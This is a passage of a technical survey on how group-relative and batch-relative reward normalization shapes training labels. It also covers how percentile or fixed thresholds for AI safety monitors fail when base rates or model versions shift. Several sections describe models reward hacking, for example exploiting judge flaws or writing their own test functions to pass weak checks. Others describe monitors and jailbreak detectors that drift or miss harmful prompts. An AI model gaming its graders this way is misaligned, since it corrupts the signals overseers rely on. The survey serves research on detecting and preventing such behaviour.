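The last term is the same for every answer in a stratum. In the example with twenty answers, it is +0.4 or −0.4 and accounts for 64% of the variance of the pooled labels. *Stratified GRPO* calls this a structural flaw that unfairly penalizes attempts from low-reward strata. When the strata are prompts, this slightly overstates the problem, because in training the extra term mostly adds noise. But a monitor trained on the labels from the graded example would learn to recognize hard prompts instead of bad answers.

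### Taking only the spread from the larger pool

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose two versions of their method. The simpler one uses the mean and spread of the whole batch, so it works even with one answer per prompt. The other, for reasoning and tool use, takes the mean from the group and the spread from the batch:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (spread of these differences over the whole batch)

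The difference appears if we add a third prompt to the example, with five of ten answers correct. The pooled mean and spread are both still 0.5.

| Answer | Group's mean and spread | Batch's mean and spread | Group's mean, batch's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy prompt | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.26 |
| Wrong, easy prompt | −3.00 | −1.00 | −2.38 |
| Correct, medium prompt | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.32 |
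| Wrong, medium prompt | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.32 |
| Correct, hard prompt | +3.00 | +1.00 | +2.38 |
| Wrong, hard prompt | −0.33 | −1.00 | −0.26 |

The method in the last column still compares answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't give extra weight to easy and hard prompts as GRPO does. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that normalizing a whole batch with the same two constants doesn't change the update's best solution.

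Hu and colleagues exaggerate when they argue that the tiny spread of a group with nearly equal rewards makes its advantages "explode". In a group of eight, no group-normalized advantage can exceed 2.65. They also object that GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt, not for being good in general. This is true, but it applies equally to their own version that subtracts the group's mean.

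Their chat experiment suggests that comparing a group of answers to the same prompt isn't always necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with one answer per prompt scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with four answers per prompt. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, with the largest gap on puzzles harder than those in training. In an extreme test with only 30 training questions, GRPO learned to answer 95% of them but solved none of the following year's competition problems in single attempts. REINFORCE++ answered 71% of the training questions and solved 2.5% of the new problems, so it overfitted less but hardly learned to solve new problems either.

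The version that uses the group's mean averaged 24.1% on competition mathematics with a coding tool, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. Hu and colleagues also changed the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the normalization may not explain the whole gain.

"Tricks or Traps?" by Liu and colleagues isolates the effect better. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in one software framework, on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems. When they subtracted the group's mean from each reward, dividing by the batch's spread gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's spread. In a separate test, they subtracted the batch's mean instead. Dividing by the batch's spread then destabilized training on easy problems, where most answers soon earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard ones.

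Hu and colleagues cite this study as third-party validation, but one of its authors is Jian Hu, who is also first author of *REINFORCE++*. The study attributes the benefit of using the batch's spread to smaller updates, so a lower learning rate might bring some of the same benefit. However, Ge and colleagues got better training accuracy with the group's spread, and Mistral found no significant difference. The source of the spread therefore seems to matter less than the source of the mean.

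### When difficulty swamps the comparison

A study of document search shows how badly a pooled mean can work. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add helpful words to search queries and documents. The reward was a ranking score between 0 and 1. Some queries are much harder than others and score low however well the model expands them.

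With REINFORCE++'s batch normalization, the expansions of a query often got all positive or all negative labels, depending on the query's difficulty. When all the expansions of a text were equally useful, their rewards differed only by sampling noise of about 0.00001, but GRPO divided by the group's spread, which turned that noise into full-sized labels. The researchers therefore subtracted the group's mean without dividing by the spread.

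They also rescaled the advantages of queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents separately, because irrelevant documents made up most of each batch and would otherwise have dominated training. On the NFCorpus test collection, the method raised the score for keyword search from 0.363 to 0.403. Group normalization, batch normalization and the new method without the rescaling all ended between 0.364 and 0.376. Subtracting the group's mean was therefore not enough, and the mix of texts in the batch also mattered.

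*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) handles a similar imbalance by normalizing twice. It compares attempts at the same prompt, then normalizes the advantages of all tokens within each task category so that no category dominates. But the second step can change an advantage's sign. If failed attempts are longer, their many tokens pull the category's average below zero. Subtracting that average raises every advantage, so an attempt slightly below average for its prompt can get a positive label.

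### Sorting prompts by difficulty

Difficulty-aware grouping is a compromise between comparing answers within one prompt and comparing them across the whole batch. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) applies it to models that answer questions about images. The paper's method, Durian, keeps each prompt's own mean but calculates the spread from all the answers to prompts of similar difficulty.

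Durian measures difficulty by the visual complexity of the image and by the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability of its answers. It sorts prompts by visual complexity into the simplest quarter, the middle half and the most complex quarter, and it divides confidence into more levels. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the advantages from these two groupings and GRPO's advantage.

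The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,100 geometry problems and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 56.9% |
| GRPO with Durian | 59.2% |
| DAPO | 57.3% |
| DAPO with Durian | 59.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.3% is relative to the untrained model. Durian gained about two points over GRPO or DAPO. Changing the number of confidence levels made a similar difference. Average accuracy was 55.9% with four levels, which is below plain DAPO, and 58.5% with twelve.

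Durian aims to stop very easy and very hard prompts from getting too much weight, but sorting prompts accurately by difficulty would work against this. If a level contained only prompts the model solves 10% of the time, the spread of all their rewards would be 0.3. A single success in a group of eight would then get 0.875 / 0.3 = +2.92, slightly more than GRPO's +2.65. Durian limits the weight of such prompts only to the extent that image complexity and confidence fail to predict success, so that each level also contains prompts of medium difficulty. Its benefit may come mainly from a steadier spread, and a run with randomly assigned levels would help check this.

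### Users who want different things

Difficulty can also depend on who is asking. Some users are happy with almost any short reply, while others want specialist detail that the model rarely gets right. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) analyzes the effect of pooling rewards from different users for the same query. The pooled mean and spread are wrong for each user, and the error grows the more the users disagree. A poor answer for an easily satisfied user can score above the pooled mean, while a good answer for a demanding user can score below it.

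*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called P-GRPO, which sorts users into clusters and compares each answer's reward with all the earlier rewards in that user's cluster. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to pick which of several films a person watched next, and the ten clusters were based on age, gender and occupation.

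| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalizing each cluster within the current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Randomly assigned clusters gave no gain, so the paper's own clusters carried real information. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO on what appears to be the same test. The gap between clusters barely narrowed, although the paper presents the method as a way to protect minority preferences.

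The paper's explanation is weaker than its results. It argues that GRPO's groups mix different users' preferences, but in the paper's own algorithm every group contains answers to one prompt for one user. Its numerical example has three clusters, with success rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage in these clusters is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and the paper says that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers when applied to the means and spreads in the example.

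P-GRPO changes the pool by comparing each answer with its cluster's average reward over all of training. Its labels therefore include the difference between the prompt's mean and the cluster's mean, so within a cluster they again favor answers to easy prompts. But silent groups now get labels, which may be one source of the gain. The long history can also make labels outdated. If a cluster's average reward has risen steadily from 0.4 to 0.8, its average over all of training is 0.6, and an answer scoring 0.7 gets a positive label even though the model now usually does better.

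### One exploit changes every label

Even answers to the same prompt for the same user may not be comparable if one of them exploits a flaw in the judge. Suppose a judge scores four honest answers 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives the best one a group-normalized advantage of +1.34. If an exploiting answer replaces the weakest one and scores 1.0, the three remaining honest answers all get negative advantages, and the advantage of the best one falls to −0.11.

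*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that catching an exploit and shrinking its advantage afterwards isn't enough, because the exploit has already shifted the baseline for the other answers. The method scores each answer in two ways and treats a large disagreement between the scores as a warning. It gives each answer a reliability between 0 and 1 and uses this to reduce the influence of unreliable answers before calculating the baseline.

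In one experiment, an answer keeps full reliability until the training judge scores it about 0.16 higher than a second judge does. At a gap of 0.3, its reliability is about 7%. The method also weakens the update for the whole group when most of the group's answers look unreliable.

Take a group of eight in which seven honest answers get 0 and an exploit gets a high reward, and suppose the exploit's reliability is 0.01. The table follows from a result that Tian and colleagues prove:

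| Use of the reliability | Exploit's advantage | Each honest answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Multiply the finished advantage | +0.03 | −0.38 |
| Also weight the group's mean and spread | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| *STAR-GRPO* | at most 0.01 in size | at most 0.0014 in size |

Weighting the mean and spread helps less than expected because giving the exploit less weight also shrinks the spread, and dividing by a smaller spread magnifies what is left. *STAR-GRPO* avoids this by using one scale for the whole batch and a separate center for each prompt, much like the second version of REINFORCE++.

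Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by scoring answers against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite provided the second opinion without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, gave the new method's answers an average score of 0.317 and GRPO's 0.271, although GPT-4o-mini rated GRPO's answers slightly higher. The share of criteria credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by Claude fell only from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the unearned credit remained.

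GRPO had no second judge in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from the second judge's information rather than from where the method applies the weights. The method also depends on the judges making different mistakes. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both judges' scores equally, no test based on disagreement between the scores can detect it.

### Where to spend a few strong checks

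When a reliable check takes too many resources to run on every answer, the mix of answers in each group can help a developer decide where to use it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks in which a model learned to pass a weak test without solving the problem. In one environment, the model could write its own test function, which the grader then ran. The problem's real tests served as the reliable check.

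An undetected cheat gets a larger advantage when fewer other answers pass. In a group of 16, its advantage is +3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, +1.68 if four pass in total and +0.56 if twelve do. (The study calculates the standard deviation using one less than the group size.) The proposed method therefore checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until its budget runs out.

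The penalty matters as much as the order. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and a failing one 0.5. Consider a group with four cheats and twelve honest failures:

| Reward for a detected cheat | Cheat's advantage | Honest failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no check) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Treating a cheat as an ordinary failure only removes the group's training signal. Giving the cheat a reward of −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, reverses every label, so the honest failures get positive labels although they are still wrong.

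The researchers started from a 4-billion-parameter model that cheated in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps. Each method could check a third of the passing answers, with −2.5 as the penalty. The ranges cover three runs, except that the last row is a single run:

| Answers checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near 0% |
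| Groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| None | 53% |

The winning method also used about half as many strong checks as the two random methods, because fewer answers passed as the cheating stopped. When a detected cheat earned 0.5 instead of −2.5, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46%, no better than checking eight random groups. The method worked with a budget of 20% but not 10%.

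Checking the groups with the fewest passes first led to less cheating than checking groups in random order, but made no detectable difference to accuracy on new programming problems. The ordering also works only while many cheats are in groups with few passes. In the runs with the weaker penalty, cheating spread until over 80% of cheats were in groups where at least twelve of the sixteen answers passed. The study assumes that the strong check makes no mistakes, and training would push the model toward any mistakes it does make.

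### When the batch decides what is correct

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on questions that have no answer key. It answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The reward is a relative label, even though it marks answers right or wrong as a checker would, because the same answer can count as correct in one batch and incorrect in the next.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers to one question. Eighteen share the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four are wrong in other ways. The eighteen win the vote and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. After normalization, the common wrong answer has an advantage of +0.88 and the correct answer has −1.13. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote more easily.

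*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that weak majorities are worse still. With only five votes out of 32, the winning answer would get +2.32, so the least trustworthy label has the strongest effect on each answer it rewards. The paper proposes rewarding the most common answer only if it has enough votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. But this wouldn't help when a large majority is wrong, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder.

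A high share of correct rewards can hide the problem. If all 32 answers are wrong and the five that agree are rewarded, the other 27 rightly get 0, so 84% of the rewards are correct even though every positive one is a mistake. When Shen and colleagues checked a run on mathematics problems, about 94% of the rewards were correct, but by the end wrong answers that received a positive reward made up 82% of the reward errors.

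*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small model throughout training on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The majority answer was almost always wrong from the start. As training continued, agreement among the answers rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Once all the answers to a question agree, they receive the same label, and comparing them gives no training signal, so further training on the vote can't correct the mistake.

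Shen and colleagues' remedy is to use a standard from outside the batch. They train a separate model, the rectifier, to recognize correct solutions, using other questions with known answers. During test-time training, the rectifier checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, no answer gets a reward.

On one fixed set of 92,160 answers, this reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model and test, but the size of the gain depended on the rectifier. On a set of competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 56.1% with majority voting, 57.1% with a rectifier of its own size, and 59.4% with a 4-billion-parameter rectifier.

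## What happens to percentile thresholds when the share of bad cases changes?

Before anyone looks at the outputs, a percentile threshold fixes the share, q, that will be labelled bad. This works as long as q matches the base rate, b, which is the share that are actually bad. But b can change when the model improves or new users arrive, while q stays where the developer set it.

### The best that any ranking can do

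Suppose a judge ranks transcripts of an AI agent's work perfectly, so that every bad transcript is below every good one, and a rule marks the worst share q as bad. If q is larger than b, the rule marks all the bad transcripts and then fills its quota with good ones. If q is smaller than b, the quota runs out while there are still bad transcripts left. Precision is the share of marked transcripts that are bad, and recall is the share of bad transcripts that the rule marks, so

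precision = the smaller of 1 and b/q

recall = the smaller of 1 and q/b

With 1,000 transcripts and q = 5%, the rule always marks 50:

| Base rate | Bad transcripts | Good ones marked bad | Bad ones labelled fine | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 45 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 200 | 0 | 150 | 100% | 25% |

A real judge makes some ranking mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. A better judge can get closer to these limits but can't raise them.

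Overall accuracy hides the problem when bad cases are rare. With a perfect ranking, the share of wrong labels is the difference between q and b, which is 4.5% at a base rate of 0.5%. A developer could correctly report that 95.5% of labels are right even though nine out of ten marks are false.

### Small batches

In a small batch, the share of bad cases varies by chance even if the base rate never changes. Suppose b and q are both 5% and each batch has 20 transcripts, so the rule marks the worst one. The average batch contains exactly one bad transcript, but individual batches differ:

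| Bad transcripts in the batch | Share of batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | The rule marks a good transcript |
| One | 38% | Every label is right |
| Two or more | 26% | The rule misses at least one bad transcript |

Over many batches, only 64% of the marks are right, even though the ranking is perfect and the quota matches the base rate. Precision rises to 83% with batches of 100 and 94.5% with batches of 1,000. These figures assume that bad cases occur independently. If they come in bursts, for example because a faulty tool breaks many runs on the same day, even large batches will often contain far more or far fewer than 5% bad cases.

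### What a monitor learns from these labels

The mistakes harm a monitor trained on the labels more than random noise would, because they always affect the same kinds of transcript. The rule wrongly labels the weakest good transcripts as bad when bad cases are rare, and wrongly labels the less severe bad transcripts as good when bad cases are common.

If 0.5% of the transcripts in every batch are bad, the monitor learns to flag the worst 5%, and about 90% of its alarms will be false. A test on held-out transcripts won't show this if the same rule labelled them, because the monitor's flags will match the labels.

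Pooling batches with different base rates can have a stranger effect. Suppose a developer pools two batches of 4,000 transcripts each, one with 0.5% bad cases and the other with 20%. The rule marks the worst 200 in each batch. Assume that the bad cases are equally severe on average in both batches, and that the good ones are of similar quality.

| Kind of transcript | Marked when 0.5% are bad | Marked when 20% are bad | Share marked overall |
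|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of the bad ones | 5 of 5 | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Other bad ones | 15 of 15 | 0 of 600 | 2% |
| Weakest good ones | 180 of 180 | 0 of 145 | 55% |
| Other good ones | 0 of 3,800 | 0 of 3,055 | 0% |

The judge ranked the transcripts in both batches correctly, but the monitor reads one transcript at a time and doesn't know which batch it came from. If the monitor is flexible enough to fit the labels closely, it will learn to rate a weak but acceptable transcript as far more suspicious than a moderately bad one. A simpler monitor would probably smooth out this reversal, but it would still have to learn its threshold from contradictory examples.

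### A case where the percentile worked

Educational testing provides good evidence for percentile thresholds. One testing company uses a program to score students' written responses and report its confidence in each score. Responses arrive over several weeks, and the system sends roughly the 10% of each batch with the lowest confidence to human raters. Researchers compared this rule with an absolute confidence cutoff based on all the responses to a question, using ten questions with about 70,000 responses each.

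The two rules agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The rules shared 91% of their flags on the question where they agreed least and 98% on the question where they agreed most.

The two rules probably agreed so often because the batches were large and alike. Each comparison covered responses to one question from students in one grade, and 70,000 responses over several weeks would average roughly 2,000 or more a day. If batches of 2,500 differed only by chance, the two rules would share about 98% of their flags, as they did on the questions where they agreed most. On the question where they agreed least, the batches were probably smaller or less alike.

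However, the comparison doesn't show that 10% was the right share to flag. Both rules flagged the same number of responses on each question, so they would have agreed just as well if 3% or 30% of the scores had needed checking. The researchers also had no independent judgment of which responses needed a human rater.

This is less of a problem for the company because its flags only mean "among the least confident", and a human rater then decides the score. A false flag leads to one extra reading, and a fixed quota keeps the raters' workload predictable. A pipeline that trains a monitor on the flags as examples of bad work has no human rater to correct the false ones.

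The share of bad cases also affects how much the ranking matters under a fixed quota. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 20% of a model's answers for review. When 5% of the answers were wrong, both methods left almost the same exposure to wrong answers. When 10% to 30% were wrong, one method did better.

### Matching the quota to the base rate

Image recognition researchers faced this problem in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model in training labels the rest, and the developer keeps only the labels that seem reliable. An earlier method, FixMatch, kept a label when the model's confidence was above a fixed cutoff, typically 0.95. But confidence scores shift during training and differ between categories, so *PercentMatch* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used percentiles instead. For each category,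 such as "cat", the highest-scoring 2% of images count as containing it and the lowest-scoring 10% as not containing it. The images in between get no label for that category.

This rule needs an exception for rare categories. In MS-COCO, a standard image collection, only 128 of the 82,783 training images contain a hair drier. Marking the top 2% would label 1,656 images as containing one, and at most 8% of those labels could be right. PercentMatch avoids this by using the labelled images to adjust the percentile. If more than 98% of them lack a category, it uses that larger share as the percentile. For hair driers, the rule then marks only about the top 0.15%.

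Common categories cause less trouble. People appear in 55% of the images, so the top 2% leaves out nearly all the images with people, but most of those stay unlabelled. An oversight pipeline could do the same by leaving the middle of each batch unlabelled instead of calling every unmarked output good. In the earlier example with 200 bad transcripts, this could keep many of the 150 missed ones from being used as examples of good work.

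With 10% of the MS-COCO images labelled, PercentMatch reached a mean average precision of 37.6%, compared with 35.3% for FixMatch. This score measures how well a model ranks images for each category. With 2% labelled, the scores were 21.5% and 21.1%. PercentMatch also changed the weight given to the model's self-made labels in training, so the percentile thresholds may not account for the whole gain.

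Xie, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning*, went further and set the thresholds for every category from its share of the labelled images. They point out that even a perfect model needs the right share to know where to cut. They also prove that, with high probability, the share among n labelled examples differs from the share among m unlabelled ones by at most

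√(log n / 2n) + √(log m / 2m)

With 5% of MS-COCO labelled, this guarantees an error of no more than about 4 percentage points. That limit is useful for the "person" category, which appears in more than half of the images, but not for a category that appears in 0.5% of them. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this limit, and Xie and colleagues found that the two shares matched almost perfectly on their data. But the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same mix. If the base rate has changed since the developer collected the labels, a threshold based on the old share will be in the wrong place.

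Another approach is to let the number of marks depend on how unusual the cases are. *ASTRA* (2026), a system for finding unusual objects in astronomical data, uses a statistical rule known as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For each object, it calculates a p-value, which is the chance that an ordinary object would look at least as unusual. It then sorts the N p-values from the smallest upwards, finds the largest k for which

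k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × 0.01 / N

and flags the first k objects. If no k satisfies the condition, it flags nothing. Among 1,000 cases, a single bad one needs a p-value of at most 0.00001, but if there are 200 bad ones, the 200th needs only 0.002. The rule can therefore flag none, one or hundreds, depending on the batch.

*ASTRA* tested the rule on ten artificial datasets in which between 1% and 15% of the objects were anomalous. On average, the share the rule flagged was within 2 percentage points of the true share, and typical precision and recall were both above 90%. The rule flagged nothing when the anomalous objects didn't stand out from the rest, so an empty list doesn't prove that a batch has no bad cases.

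This rule would be hard to use with an AI judge. *ASTRA* gets its very small p-values by assuming that ordinary objects follow a particular statistical distribution. A judge's scores are often bunched at a few values, so a developer would probably have to estimate the p-values from examples of good work. The developer would need about 100,000 good transcripts to show that only one in 100,000 scores as badly as the one being tested, and those transcripts would be a large fixed reference set.

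### Fixed cuts fail when the scores move

A fixed numerical cut avoids the quota altogether. Suppose a monitor marks every transcript that scores below some value, and this cut catches 80% of bad transcripts while wrongly marking 1% of good ones. That 1% is the false-positive rate. The number of marks then rises and falls with the base rate:

| Base rate | Marks per 1,000 | Good ones marked bad | Bad ones missed | Precision |
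|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14 | 10 | 1 | 29% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 81% |
| 20% | 168 | 8 | 40 | 95% |

This monitor ranks cases imperfectly, but at base rates of 0.5% and 20% it makes far fewer mistakes than flagging the worst 5% of a perfect ranking. Its precision still changes with the base rate, because false alarms outnumber real ones when bad cases are rare. But its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, as long as good and bad cases score as they did before.

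In practice, scores often change. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. In a million harmless messages, that would be 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. Both sets contained only harmless messages, but they differed in other ways, including language. 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages.

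The gap can be wider when developers set the threshold on curated examples. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors of prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with four chatbots. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% on 200 ordinary instructions from a curated dataset. On real users' harmless prompts, one detector's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot exceeded 5%.

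Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For one detector paired with Llama 2, average detection fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. That drop overstates the loss, because the old threshold also flagged about 20% of users' harmless prompts, and the detector could not have reached 95.4% at the intended false-positive rate.

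### When an update moves the threshold

Scores can also change when the developer updates the model a monitor is built on. Shire and Kim studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and score each prompt for harmfulness. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

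After one update of a Mistral model, the probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A developer who checked only how well the probe ranked prompts would have missed the problem, because its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so it flags 1% of them. If the update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9% of harmless prompts. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, because every score rises by the same amount. In Shire and Kim's experiments, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the changes in the false-positive rate.

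An update can also make a monitor too lenient. After another Mistral update, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the probe caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases were in a group made up mostly of base models that developers had turned into chat models, so routine updates may be less disruptive.

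A percentile would have been unaffected if all the scores had risen by the same amount. Quantile transfer uses this property to repair the threshold without labels. Before the update, the developer measures what share of a traffic sample scores above the threshold. After the update, the developer sets a new threshold so that the same share of traffic scores above it. In Shire and Kim's tests with samples of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

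The repair fails if the share of harmful prompts changes at the same time. When that share rose from 1% of the traffic to 5%, the threshold became so strict that the probe missed most of the harmful prompts. The false-positive rate also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target.

The recall formula from the start of this section explains why. On the first dataset, Aegis 2.0, the original threshold caught about 40% of harmful prompts. In 1,000 prompts, it therefore flagged about 10 harmless ones and 4 of the 10 harmful ones, or 1.4% of the traffic. If 50 prompts are harmful after the update, a threshold that still flags only 14 can catch at most 28% of them. The same calculation gives limits for the second dataset, WildGuardMix, where the original threshold caught about 70%:

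| Harmful share after the update | Aegis 2.0, highest possible detection | Aegis 2.0, measured | WildGuardMix, highest possible detection | WildGuardMix, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 21–23% | 34% | 31–32% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 3.7–5.0% | 6.8% | 6.1–6.6% |

The measured results are close to the limits, so a better probe could not have helped much. Because of the quota, the monitor caught the smallest share of harmful prompts when they were most common. Running the same stored prompts through both versions of the model avoids this problem because the share of harmful prompts stays the same.

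You can't tell from unlabelled scores alone whether the traffic or the scoring has changed. If a monitor suddenly flags 5% of messages instead of 1.4%, there may be more harmful messages, or an update may have raised all the scores. Automatic drift alarms have the same problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested alarms that compare a safety classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. These alarms respond to changes in the share of harmful messages as well as changes in how people write. With mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the developer had calibrated the alarm on representative traffic.

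### Recalibrating on known good cases

A more dependable repair is to store cases that people have already confirmed to be good, score them again after each update, and move the threshold so that it flags the intended share of them. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A change in the share of harmful traffic doesn't affect this threshold, because the stored prompts are all harmless. QRPO uses the same principle when it compares new answers with a frozen set of old ones.

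This method restores the false-positive rate but may not restore the detection rate. After the Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate to 15%, the monitor caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the repaired threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. If detection falls too far, the developer has to retrain the monitor.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) applies this idea to the whole range of scores. For each new version of a security detector, the developer uses harmless examples to build a table that converts the raw scores. A converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5 to a rate of 0.1%. Users can then keep the same alarm threshold when the raw scores change.

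Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to build the table and 139,315 others to check it. The 1% level flagged 1.02% of the second set, and the 0.1% level flagged 0.1005%. Both sets were random parts of the same data, so the test shows that the conversion is accurate when legitimate transactions stay the same, but not what happens when they change, as harmless messages did between Karne's two collections.

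The number of examples matters more than it might seem. Berlin gives a rule for how many harmless ones a developer needs:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the intended false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. A developer needs about 1,600 examples to keep a 1% rate between 0.5% and 1.5%, and 40,000 to keep it between 0.9% and 1.1%. By this rule, the 1,000 prompts in Shire and Kim's repair give a relative error of about 63% in either direction. Their average rate was very close to 1% because they repeated the procedure with many random splits of the data, but a developer who does it once could easily get 0.5% or 1.5%.

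The examples also have to be harmless. A 1% threshold on 1,000 stored prompts has only about ten prompts above it. If ten of the stored prompts were harmful and scored highest, the new threshold would be above every harmless prompt in the collection. A developer therefore can't use recent traffic as a set of harmless examples just because most of it is harmless.

Good cases alone aren't enough to estimate the base rate, so someone has to label a random sample of current outputs, including ones the monitor didn't flag. With p as the base rate instead, Berlin's rule gives roughly 300 labels to estimate a base rate of 5% to within half its value, and roughly 3,200 for a base rate of 0.5%. A developer who wants to keep a percentile threshold can then set q to the estimated rate, and repeat the estimate whenever the model or its users change. The labellers need some cases with agreed answers mixed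 in, because people's standards can shift when bad cases become rare, as Lyu and colleagues found with blood cells.
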